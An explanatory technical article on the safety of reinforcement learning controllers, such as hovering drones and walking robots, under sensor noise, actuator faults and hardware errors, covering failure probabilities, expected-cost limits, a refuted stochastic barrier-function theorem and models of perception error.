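# Safety of Reinforcement Learning Agents under Sensor Noise and Hardware Faults

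## The control loop of a trained agent and where it can be disturbed

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries out actions on a machine, usually a simulated one, receives a number that scores each result, and adjusts itself to raise the scores. Engineers have used this method to make legged robots cross rough ground and racing drones beat human champions, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues recount in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). The finished controller is usually a neural network, and nobody has written down the rule it follows, so its safety is hard to argue for even when everything works. On a real machine, sensors err, motors sometimes deliver less than the controller commands, gusts blow, and the computer occasionally corrupts a stored number. Researchers who study safety under such disturbances ask how likely the machine is to end up in a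 dangerous state, given stated probabilities for each kind of disturbance, and what an engineer can prove, measure or do about it.

### How training produces a policy

A drone that has to hold its height makes a good example, because its physics fits on one line. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulated test machines for learned controllers, include a drone that moves only up and down. Its *state*, the true condition of the machine at one moment, consists of two numbers: height and vertical speed. The *action* is the total thrust T of the motors. With mass m and gravity g, the rest follows:

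vertical acceleration = T/m − g

In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated Crazyflie, a 33-gram research drone, to hover one metre above the floor. The trained controller, or *agent*, receives an *observation* of 17 numbers a hundred times a second: the errors in position and orientation, the drone's speeds, and the agent's previous action. Its *action* is a set of four motor speeds, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times the speed that keeps the drone hovering. The *policy*, the rule that turns the observation into the action, is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units and a total of 5,572 adjustable numbers.

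The *reward* is the score for one time step. In the baseline version, the drone receives 0.05 for still being in the air and up to 0.25 for its height z, calculated as 0.25·exp(−4(z − 1)²). The height term is 0.25 at one metre, 0.24 at ten centimetres above or below that, and 0.09 at half a metre above or below. Other terms increase the reward for a correct horizontal position, low speed and a level attitude, and a penalty lowers it for abrupt changes of motor speed. An *episode* is one flight. It ends when time runs out or when the drone enters an *unsafe state*, which is a state the designers have decided it must never enter, such as a height of less than ten centimetres.

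At first the network's actions are close to random and the drone crashes. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, collects a batch of experience and calculates whether the rewards after each action added up to more or less than expected. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make the better actions more probable, limiting the size of each adjustment. Lagos Suarez and colleagues stopped training after 6 million steps, just under 17 hours of simulated flight. In 100 ten-second test flights from random starting positions, the drone settled to within 2 per cent of its target.

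This procedure does not forbid unsafe states. If the drone sinks below ten centimetres, the episode ends and the agent loses any reward it could still have earned, so it learns to avoid the floor to the extent that doing so increases its reward on average.

The mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the machine will be in state s′ one step after it carries out action a in state s. The *Markov property* is the assumption that these probabilities depend only on s and a, not on how the machine reached s. The drone's height alone is not enough to define its state, since at one metre it may be rising or falling. If the state also includes vertical speed, the simple model needs no information about the drone's past to give these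 probabilities.

Whether the Markov property holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. This matters for faults because a motor that broke three seconds ago still affects the next step. The state therefore needs an entry such as "motor 2 broken". Without it, the model wrongly assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the next step.

### Once round the loop

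The agent and the machine form a *closed loop*, in which each action changes the state that the sensors measure next. The notation here follows *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that deliberately disturbs simulated robots. When the true state is s, the agent receives an observed state D_s(s) instead, and its policy uses this to choose an action a. The machine carries out D_a(a), which may differ from a, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, D_a(a)). The next round begins from s′. In what follows, D_s and D_a are random, so the same input can give different outputs.

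Randomness enters the loop at four places, and the first is the observation. Lagos Suarez and colleagues added Gaussian noise to their simulated sensors, with a standard deviation of one millimetre for position. If the drone hovers at 1.000 m, the agent may receive a reading of 1.001 m and command slightly less thrust than it should.

The next step in the loop is the executed action, which can differ from the one the agent chose. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark and taxonomy of randomness in reinforcement learning, describes an unreliable motor by a table C(ã | a), the probability that the machine carries out ã when the agent chose a. In one simple version, the machine carries out the chosen action with probability 1 − α and otherwise carries out an action drawn at random. At a hundred commands a second, α = 0.01 means about one randomly drawn action per second.

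Randomness in the environment's dynamics can also disturb the loop, even when the agent's observations are correct and the motors carry out its commands. A gust adds a random term to the drone's acceleration. The effect can be small. In flight tests with real Crazyflie drones, *CrazyMARL* (2025) reports a typical position error of 6.4 cm in still air and 7.7 cm in wind of 3.5 metres per second.

Faults can also occur in the computer that evaluates the policy, which people tend to overlook. In the *CrazyMARL* tests, the network ran on the drone's own small chip, 250 times a second. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) explains that cosmic rays and alpha particles can flip single bits in the memory that holds a network's numbers. *CREATE* (2026), a study of robots on error-prone hardware, also models errors in the calculation itself caused by the chip's supply voltage. Such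 faults can make the agent choose a wrong action from a correct observation. Neither D_s nor D_a covers this case, because both act outside the policy. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists the policy's implementation separately from the policy that training produced, but none of the selected studies it maps tested a change in the implementation.

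This list omits reward errors because they cause harm during training. A trained policy whose parameters stay fixed does not use the reward.

With the policy fixed, and with disturbances that keep the same probabilities and strike afresh at each step, the whole loop collapses into one formula. Let O(o | s) be the probability that D_s(s) comes out as o, and π(a | o) the probability that the policy, as the chip actually computes it, answers o with a. Then

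P_loop(s′ | s) = Σ O(o | s) · π(a | o) · C(ã | a) · P(s′ | s, ã)

where the sum runs over every observation o, chosen action a and executed action ã (for continuous quantities it becomes an integral). Read from left to right, the four factors are one trip round the loop. No decision remains in the result. It is a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, and the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state within a given time is a property of that chain. The formula has a price, though. Noise that drifts slowly, a motor that stays broken or a flipped bit that stays in memory all carry over from one step to the next, so the state has to record them too, and it grows. The disturbances also interact. *Fuz-RL* (2026), a method for safer training, tests observation, action and dynamics disturbances one at a time and then together, precisely because their effects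 do not simply add up.

### Why small errors matter more in a loop

In a closed loop, each error changes the states that follow, and therefore what the agent later observes and does. This differs from a single prediction task such as labeling photographs, where an error on one photograph does not change the next.

A motor fault that reduces the hovering drone's thrust by 10 per cent changes its vertical speed by only about one centimetre per second in one step of a hundredth of a second. If the fault lasts and the agent does not respond, the drone falls from one metre to ten centimetres in 1.35 seconds, or about 135 steps. A competent agent sees the height drop and adds thrust. This kind of feedback is why learned controllers survive as much disturbance as they do.

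It does not help when a height sensor always reads five centimetres too high. The agent steers until the reading is 1.00 m, so the drone hovers at 0.95 m.

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured this effect on simulated robot arms. The policies learned by copying human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but they run in the same kind of loop. Training on noisy object positions had taught them to rely less on the position reading and more on the arm's own posture, which in the demonstrations pointed towards the object. This worked on recorded states, where one set of policies shifted its estimate of the object's position by only a quarter of any error in the reading. Much of this protection was lost once the policies controlled the arm themselves. In all 15 policies that passed the preliminary checks, the arm followed a constant reading error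 more closely than the recorded-state test had indicated, and in 8 of them it followed the error fully. The posture was no longer independent evidence of where the object was, because the policy's own earlier mistakes had produced it.

### Three things that are not random disturbance

Much of the literature on "robust" agents is about adversaries, which is the first source of confusion. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lets an opponent choose the observation. For each true state s, the opponent picks from a set B(s) of permitted readings the one that hurts the agent most, and the true state stays the same. The paper's formula takes a minimum over observations instead of the average used above. In one three-state example, the policy that is best without an opponent earns no reward against one, while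 a policy that acts at random still earns some.

The drone takes 1,000 height readings in a ten-second flight. An opponent with a limit of three millimetres can push every reading upwards by the full three. The probability that independent random errors would all be upwards, whatever their size, is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. A worst-case analysis therefore assumes much worse errors than chance is likely to produce, but it does not always cover random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one millimetre exceeds three millimetres about once in 370 readings, so some 93 per cent of such flights contain at least one reading outside the opponent's limit. A proof that assumes the limit does not cover those flights.

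The "reality gap" is a lasting mismatch between the simulator and the world. Suppose the real drone weighs 36 grams and the simulated one 33. The thrust that balanced the drone in simulation is now 8 per cent short at every step of every flight, because the simulator has the wrong mass and not because of chance. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap as the average difference between the simulated and the real probabilities, for transitions and for observations. Wibowo and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say a shift requires a change in the mechanism that generates the data, so noise that has the same probabilities in training and in use is not a shift, however erratic it looks. For errors in the dynamics, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a practical test, which is to replay identical commands in the simulator and on the hardware and compare the responses. Over many repetitions, a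 mismatch shows up as a constant difference, with chance variation scattered around it.

Many simulators use Gaussian noise of fixed size, but according to Aljalbout and colleagues, real sensor noise is often non-Gaussian, state-dependent and correlated in time. The disturbance model then has its own reality gap, which introduces error into every failure probability calculated from it.

The agent's own exploration noise is the easiest of the three to mistake for a fault, because it also makes the drone behave oddly at random. During training, the agent deliberately varies its actions to find out whether others work better. This randomness is part of the policy and affects the choice of a, whereas an actuator fault acts after a is chosen. Developers commonly switch the noise off when training ends, a practice that *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024)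 analyses. Doing so changes the controller, so an agent that kept within its safety limits with the noise on may not do so with it off. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) needs extra assumptions to prove that it will. Some agents keep acting at random in service, which is why Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, counts the policy as a third source of uncertainty beside sensors and actuators. The failure probability of such an agent has to include the spread in π(a | o), which is part of the closed loop.

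## What a safety guarantee says when disturbances are random

The Markov chain of the closed loop has a definite probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given time, but people who call an agent "safe" are not always talking about that number. They may mean any of these claims, listed roughly from strongest to weakest:

- Worst case: the machine never enters an unsafe state as long as every disturbance stays inside a bounded set, for instance as long as no height reading is off by more than three millimetres.
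- Probability one: the probability that the machine ever enters an unsafe state is zero. Mathematicians call this *almost-sure* safety.
- Failure probability: the probability that the machine enters an unsafe state within k steps is at most p.
- Expected cost: each step has a cost, for instance 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and the average total per episode is at most d.

### How the claims rank

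A worst-case proof doesn't require estimating how often disturbances such as gusts occur. It implies safety with probability one only if disturbances outside the set it covers have probability zero. Gaussian noise always has some chance of falling outside the set, as in the example of the drone with a three-millimetre limit. If each disturbance has a finite number of possible outcomes and the set contains exactly those outcomes, worst-case safety and safety with probability one are equivalent, because any possible failure occurs after a finite sequence of outcomes, and every such sequence has positive probability.

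A failure probability means little without its horizon k, and it also depends on how the starting state is treated. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) requires the machine to stay safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − ε from *any* starting point in the safe region. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies for a humanoid robot and a Crazyflie drone, takes the probability over random starting states as well as random disturbances. If an agent always crashes from just one of a hundred equally likely starting positions, its failure probability is 1 per cent under this averaged version, but 100 per cent under the stricter version because that position is in the safe region.

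Some papers also give a probability that readers easily mistake for a failure probability. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy selected during training keeps its expected cost within the limit. This probability is over the randomness of the learning process, so the chance that the guarantee is wrong is at most 2δ. The chance that a particular run of the robot exceeds the limit is different and may be much larger.

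Expected cost comes last in the list because of the limits people usually choose. Suppose the cost counts unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that

P(any unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. An expected-cost limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1 per cent, and is the stronger of the two claims. A limit of 25 guarantees nothing about the failure probability, since every probability is below 25 anyway.

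### Two agents on a ledge

A small example shows how much the claims can differ. A robot moves along a row of cells numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and cell 0 is a drop. A bold agent keeps the robot close to the drop. At cell 2 or above it steps down, towards the drop, and at cell 1 it steps up. Without faults, a robot that starts at cell 2 alternates between cells 1 and 2 forever, so it is safe in every sense on the list.

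Now suppose that the motor executes each action twice with probability 0.2. A double step down from cell 2 ends in the drop. Let F(k, i) be the probability that the robot falls within k steps when it starts at cell i. Then F(k, 0) = 1, because the robot has already fallen, and F(0, i) = 0 for every other cell. For longer horizons, take one step and ask how likely a fall is in the k − 1 steps that remain:

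F(k, 1) = 0.8 · F(k − 1, 2) + 0.2 · F(k − 1, 3)

F(k, 2) = 0.8 · F(k − 1, 1) + 0.2 · F(k − 1, 0)

F(k, 3) = 0.8 · F(k − 1, 2) + 0.2 · F(k − 1, 1)

Each row of the following table comes from the one for k − 1.

| Steps k | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.328 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.649 | 0.607 |

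From cell 2, the probability of failure is 0.2 within one step and 0.328 within three. The robot cannot fail on the second step, because if it survives the first it is at cell 1, where the agent steps up. The probability of failure within k steps approaches 1 as k grows, and the robot lasts ten steps on average.

Engineers often know only an upper bound on the risk of failure in a single step. Mestres, Werner and colleagues prove that if this risk is at most δ from every safe state, the machine survives H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. On the ledge, δ is 0.2, so the probability of failure within three steps is at most 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The true probability is well below this, at 0.328, because the bound uses the full risk at every step, while the robot spends some of its time in cells from which it cannot fall in one step.

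A cautious agent keeps one cell further back, stepping down at cell 3 or above and up at cell 2 or below. Double steps alone cannot make it fall, since the worst one takes it from cell 3 to cell 1, where it steps up again. If instead the motor is intact but the sensor reads one cell too high with probability 0.1, the agent sometimes reads 3 at cell 2 and steps down to cell 1. There it reads 1 or 2 and steps up in either case, so it never falls under this fault either.

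The cautious robot can fall when both faults are present. If the sensor reads 3 at cell 2 and the motor then doubles the step, the robot lands in the drop. If the faults are independent, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 on each visit to cell 2. Starting from cell 2, the cautious robot lasts 118 steps on average, far more than ten, but it eventually falls. An engineer who tested each fault separately would never see a fall.

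The figure of 0.02 also assumes that the two faults are independent. If a dip in the supply voltage caused both, every misreading might coincide with a double step, and the probability of falling on each visit would be 0.1. If the faults never coincided, it would be zero. The individual fault rates are the same in all three cases, so a disturbance model that lists only those rates is not enough to determine whether the cautious agent is safe.

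### What an expected-cost limit leaves open

Many of the best-known algorithms for safe reinforcement learning set a limit on expected cost. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this approach to the limit having the same mathematical form as the reward, which lets much of the usual methodology be reused. This section covers what an engineer may conclude when an agent meets the limit, and a later section covers how training under the limit shapes the agent's behaviour.

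If that is all the engineer knows, the answer is Markov's inequality. For a cost C that is never negative and has a mean of at most d,

P(C ≥ c) ≤ d / c

If the mean cost per episode is at most d, then at most a fraction d/c of episodes can cost c or more, because a larger share would by itself raise the mean above d. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studies simulated robots with a cost budget of 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. With d = 25, up to a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more. In the paper's example, a policy costs 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well below the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

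They also measured the costs that trained agents incurred. On a task in which the robot must reach goals among hazards, agents trained with constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19, which was within the budget. The worst tenth of their episodes had a mean cost of 139 and accounted for about 73 per cent of the total. Across all the combinations of algorithm and task that the paper reports for this kind of navigation, the mean cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. This range is weaker evidence for the paper's title than it looks, because every other combination also exceeded the budget on average.

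Tetteh and Fleming propose applying the budget to the average over the worst tenth of episodes, called the *conditional value at risk*. An agent that passes this test exceeds the budget in at most one episode in ten. The guarantee therefore includes a failure probability again, but it is the probability of exceeding the budget rather than of ever being unsafe.

Discounting further loosens the usual limit on expected cost. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe state at step 1,000 counts about 0.00004 times as much as one at the start. An agent can therefore meet a discounted limit even if it is almost certain to fail late in the episode. The proof by Wachi and colleagues that an expected-cost limit bounds the failure probability applies only when γ = 1.

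An undiscounted count of unsafe steps has the opposite fault when the harm is permanent. Suppose the bold robot stays in the drop after it falls, and every step there counts as unsafe. Over three steps the expected count is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.328 = 0.728, more than twice the failure probability of 0.328. A designer who accepts a failure probability of up to 0.4, but enforces it by limiting the expected count to 0.4, would reject this robot even though it qualifies. As Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues note, a limit on a suitable cost can imply a limit on the failure probability without being equivalent to it.

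Expected cost makes sense for harm that adds up, such as wear on a gearbox. It is a poor measure of harm that ends the mission, because a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs, as *SteinGate* (2026) points out.

### Why Gaussian noise rules out permanent safety

Gaussian noise poses a problem for claims of safety over unlimited time because it has no largest possible value. Suppose a machine must keep some quantity, such as its sideways position, between two limits while Gaussian noise pushes it at every step. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) observes that such a machine leaves any bounded region with probability one if it runs forever. Eventually, one push is large enough to throw it out in a single step.

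Better control does not remove the problem. Suppose the controller cancels all earlier errors and aims for the exact centre at each step, so that the next position is the centre plus one noise value. No controller can do better, since aiming anywhere else brings one limit closer and raises the chance of leaving. If q is the chance of leaving in one step, the machine survives k steps with probability (1 − q)^k, which shrinks towards zero. With ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps:

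| Distance from centre to each limit | Chance of leaving per step | Chance of lasting an hour | Average time until it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 0.000063 | 0.10 | 26 minutes |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00000057 | 0.98 | 48 hours |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.000000002 | 0.99993 | 1.6 years |

Permanent safety is therefore impossible, but a little extra room keeps the system safe for much longer. This is why researchers who assume Gaussian noise mostly prove statements about a fixed number of steps. In *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, for example, Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025) set out to keep the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps below a chosen ε. The risk at each step must then be very small. Under the formula of Mestres, Werner and colleagues, running for an hour with a failure probability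 of at most 1 per cent requires a risk of no more than 0.00000028 per step.

Counting failures in hardware experiments cannot come close to confirming such numbers. The same researchers tested one of their controllers on a four-legged robot that had to cross a slanted, slippery ramp three metres long. The robot consistently slid out of the permitted strip without the controller, but stayed inside on four runs out of five with it. This is a clear improvement, but four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

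The impossibility depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the region is bounded on all sides. Mestres, Werner and colleagues state the result without this condition, but noise alone does not make failure certain. A robot that walks steadily away from a cliff, with nothing dangerous on the other side, faces less risk with each step. These risks can add up to less than one, so the robot may never fall. It still isn't safe with probability one, because the first push can be too large. For the same reason, the supermartingale certificates described in a later section can bound the chance of failure over unlimited time only where the risk per step does not stay above some fixed level.

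The other assumption is that the noise has no upper limit. In a physical machine it must have one, since no gust is infinitely strong and every sensor has a finite range. But in a worst-case analysis, there may be no controller that can be proven safe against the strongest conceivable gust. Engineers who choose a probability model instead have to trust its far tail, where they have little data. If the noise is Gaussian, someone recording ten values a second would wait 48 hours on average to see one at least five standard deviations from the mean.

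Research on walking robots has largely accepted that falls will happen. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) studies simple simulated walkers on ground whose slope changes randomly with each step, and reports that with any amount of Gaussian roughness, the probability of a fall tends to 1 over time. Researchers therefore compare walkers by their *mean first passage time*, the average number of steps before a fall. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies this measure to trained policies and calls walkers that rarely fall *metastable*.

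The calculation uses the eigenvalues of the table of transition probabilities. The largest is 1, for the state "fallen", which the walker never leaves. The second largest is the share of surviving walkers that survive one more step, once the starting position no longer matters. For the bold robot on the ledge this is 0.906, which corresponds to an average life of 10.7 steps. The exact averages are 10 steps starting from cell 2 and 11.25 from cells 1 and 3. An average life is easy to over-read, because when the risk per step is small and constant, about 63 per cent of runs end before reaching it.

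### The theorem that promised safety with probability one

In 2021 *Automatica* published a theorem that seemed to offer permanent safety under Gaussian noise. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020), the preprint of that article, considers machines in continuous time, whose controllers can react at every instant. This makes the guarantee more plausible, because noise has only a very small effect over a very short time, and the controller can respond before the effect builds up.

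The theorem concerns a *barrier function* h, which assigns a number to every state. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on the edge and negative outside. As the machine moves, h changes according to

dh = μ dt + σ dW

Here μ is the average rate of change, which the controller can influence, and σ is the strength of the noise. W is *Brownian motion*, the path produced by adding up countless tiny independent Gaussian pushes. Clark's condition was μ ≥ −h at every safe state. This lets h fall on average well inside the region, but requires it to fall more slowly as the state nears the edge. According to the theorem, the machine would stay safe for all time with probability one if the controller always met this condition.

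This was attractive because the controller never has to apply an infinitely large input. Several later papers relied on the guarantee. Clark's university lists 94 citations of the article, and the abstract on the same listing still includes the claim of safety with probability one.

The theorem is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023), by So, Clark and Fan, one of whom is the theorem's author, gives a one-dimensional counterexample. Let the state x be a Brownian motion with no control, let the safe region be x ≥ 0, and let h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h wherever h is positive, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion does not stay above zero. If it starts at 1, it reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 0.32 and within a hundred units with probability 0.92.

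The condition restricts only the average change in h, which does not determine how far a random path strays. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Safe Control in the Presence of Stochastic Uncertainties* that most methods choose or check actions by the expected change of the barrier function, while safety depends on its lowest value over a whole period. They derived equations for the exact distribution of that lowest value and of the time of first exit.

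Clark's proof has an error in its induction over time. The proof divides time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, upwards or downwards, and shows for each interval in turn that h stays above a second process that is easier to analyse. This covers all of time only if the crossing moments go on to infinity, and for Brownian motion they do not. Once a Brownian path touches a level, it crosses it infinitely often within any length of time, however short, so all the crossing moments after the start coincide. The induction passes through infinitely many intervals of zero length and never gets beyond that first moment.

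Clark's article also contained a second construction, the *reciprocal* barrier function B, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe region. The original proof of its guarantee had the same gap, but the guarantee still holds. So and colleagues proved it using a measure of how long a random path stays at a level, which avoids counting crossings. In *Author's Reply to 'Comment(s) on "Control barrier functions for stochastic systems"'* (2025), Clark agrees that the first theorem is incorrect and gives a corrected proof for the reciprocal construction.

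Setting B = 1/h turns the valid result into a repaired condition on h:

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² · α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The new term σ²/h makes the difference. With σ = 1, the average push away from the edge has to be about 10 at h = 0.1 and about 100 at h = 0.01, and it grows without limit as h approaches zero. The uncontrolled Brownian motion has no push at all, so it no longer qualifies.

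Work by So and colleagues shows that unlimited control is not enough to make reciprocal barrier functions work, contrary to what some researchers had concluded. If μ/σ² grows like 1/√h and the noise does not fade, the push becomes infinite at the edge, but the machine still reaches the edge with positive probability. To prevent this, μ/σ² has to grow at least as fast as 1/(2h). With B = 1/h, the repaired condition requires about twice that.

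No motor can deliver this. The Crazyflie controllers in the first section could command at most 1.5 times the hovering speed, and when the push is bounded and the noise is steady, the machine always has some chance of reaching the edge. For example, if h rises at an average rate of 1 with σ = 1, a machine that starts at h = 1 reaches the edge at some time with probability e⁻², about 0.14. A trained agent also acts only at intervals, every hundredth of a second on that drone. Between commands, noise acts on the machine without any response, so the problem is again one of discrete steps, as in the table above.

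## Sensor noise and perception errors

Gaussian noise is the easiest sensor error to analyse but often not the most dangerous. If a drone's height reading has a new random error of about a millimetre a hundred times a second, the errors largely cancel. But if the reading freezes at 1.00 m, the drone can fall to the floor without the reading changing. An error's duration can matter more than its size, and it also determines whether the closed loop is still a simple Markov chain.

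### How sensors err

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) lists ten ways sensors fail, including the noise, bias, drift and scaling in this table. Here s_t is the true value at step t.

| Error | Reading at step t | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | s_t + ε_t, with ε_t drawn from N(0, σ²) | electrical noise in the sensor |
| Uniform noise | s_t + u_t, with u_t anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 | rounding to steps of size Δ |
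| Constant bias | s_t + b | faulty calibration |
| Drift | s_t + c·t | slow warming of the sensor |
| Scaling | k·s_t | wrong conversion factor |
| Dropout | 0 with probability p, otherwise s_t | loose contact, lost data |
| Delay | the true value at step t − d | time needed to process an image |
| Frozen reading | the same as at step t − 1 | crashed sensor software |

Real faults can be far larger than the one-millimetre noise of the simulated Crazyflie. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) cites aerospace records of constant biases between 1.2 and 60 per cent of the nominal value, and of sensors that reported only 0.3 to 0.7 times the true signal. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), which injects faults into robots, also lists dead zones, which are ranges where a sensor stops responding.

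The effect of a dropout depends on what zero represents in the agent's observation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs to trained agents, simulates lost data by setting each number in the observation to zero with a chosen probability. The hovering agent of Lagos Suarez and colleagues receives its height error, so a zero indicates that the drone is exactly at its target height, even during a fall. If the agent received the height itself, the same zero would indicate that the drone was on the floor, and the agent would probably command more thrust.

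Brandt and colleagues also tested the effect of these faults on models that estimate one quantity from several sensors. They disturbed one sensor at a time, across nine datasets and six types of model. Every model did worse than always predicting the average in at least one setting. They note that faulty readings often stay within the physically plausible range, so a check for impossible values would miss them.

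A neural network that interprets camera images makes errors that no simple formula describes. Engineers instead count them in a *confusion matrix*. If C(s, o) is the number of test images from state s for which the network reported o, the estimated probability of that report is

O(o | s) = C(s, o) / Σ C(s, o′)

where the sum runs over all possible reports o′. The error probabilities can differ from state to state, unlike those of the Gaussian noise in the table.

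*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports error counts for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images and 54 per cent of dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, it was right 499 times but gave the same wrong heading 621 times. Because these errors lean so strongly in one direction, they do not cancel out over time.

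### Noise as a change of policy

Suppose that the sensor makes a fresh random error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose also that the policy has no memory and chooses its action from the current reading alone. In state s the agent then takes action a with probability

π̄(a | s) = Σ O(o | s) · π(a | o)

These are the first two factors of the loop formula in the first section, added up over all readings o. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, call π̄ the disturbed policy. If the motors work, the loop formula shortens to

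P_loop(s′ | s) = Σ π̄(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

with the sum over all actions a. This is the Markov chain of an agent that has a perfect sensor and follows π̄. For safety, then, a noisy sensor is equivalent to a perfect sensor with a more erratic policy, and any method that can analyse random policies can analyse this kind of noise.

For example, when the cautious robot on the ledge is at cell 2, its sensor reads 3 with probability 0.1, and the robot then steps down. So π̄(down | 2) = 0.1 and π̄(up | 2) = 0.9. The robot falls exactly as often as one with a perfect sensor that chooses to step down at cell 2 with probability 0.1.

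The formula averages the probabilities of actions rather than the actions themselves. For example, a policy might steer left of a tree when the tree seems slightly to the right, and right of it otherwise. If the tree is straight ahead, noise makes the agent choose left or right at random, but never straight on. However, the agent chooses again at every step, and a car that keeps alternating between left and right may still hit the tree.

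Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure the damage done by noise as a policy's expected reward without noise minus its expected reward with noise. By this measure, a policy that takes the same action in every state is perfectly robust, because no misreading can change what it does. Such a policy can still be unsafe. For example, a drone that always commanded the same thrust could not correct a fall.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that action noise only changes the transition probabilities, whereas observation noise breaks the Markov property. This is consistent with the account above, because the property fails for the sensor readings but holds for the true states once the policy is fixed. The readings do not form a Markov chain because earlier readings carry information about the present state that the latest one lacks. An engineer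 can therefore use the simple chain of true states to check a finished memoryless policy, but finding the best possible policy is a *partially observable* MDP problem, in which the agent may do better by remembering earlier readings.

### Errors that outlast a time step

The averaged policy chooses wrong actions when errors persist across frames. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten and the misses are independent, it misses five given frames in a row with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. If the misses are fully correlated, so that it misses every frame or none, the probability is 0.1. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers ten metres in five frames.

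Most detectors probably lie between these extremes. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe misses by a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed". It has two settings, the overall share of time in each state and the average length of a stay. If a gap lasts L frames on average, another miss follows a miss with probability 1 − 1/L, and the chance of missing five given frames is 0.1 · (1 − 1/L)⁴. All the detectors in this table miss one frame in ten:

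| Average length of a gap | Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing five frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 frames (independent) | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 frames | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 10 frames | 0.9 | 0.066 |
| Unlimited (fully correlated) | 1 | 0.1 |

An accuracy figure of 90 per cent thus leaves the chance of a half-second gap in detection uncertain by a factor of ten thousand. However, if a single miss were enough to cause an accident, the fully correlated detector would be safer than the independent one, because its probability of missing at least one of 50 frames is 0.1 rather than 0.995.

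Causes that persist across frames, such as rain, produce errors that persist too. In a test with heavy rain and a partly hidden object, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a detection confidence of about 0.05 at the distance where the car had to start braking, against a required 0.75. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) treats errors as fully correlated over time, determining only once, when a hazard appears, whether the car overlooks it.

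For an error that lasts the whole run, the order of averaging has to change. With fresh errors, an engineer can average the policy over the errors and then calculate the failure probability. With a lasting error m, such as a bias or a dark evening, the engineer has to calculate the failure probability for each m separately and average the results:

P(failure) = Σ P(m) · P(failure | m)

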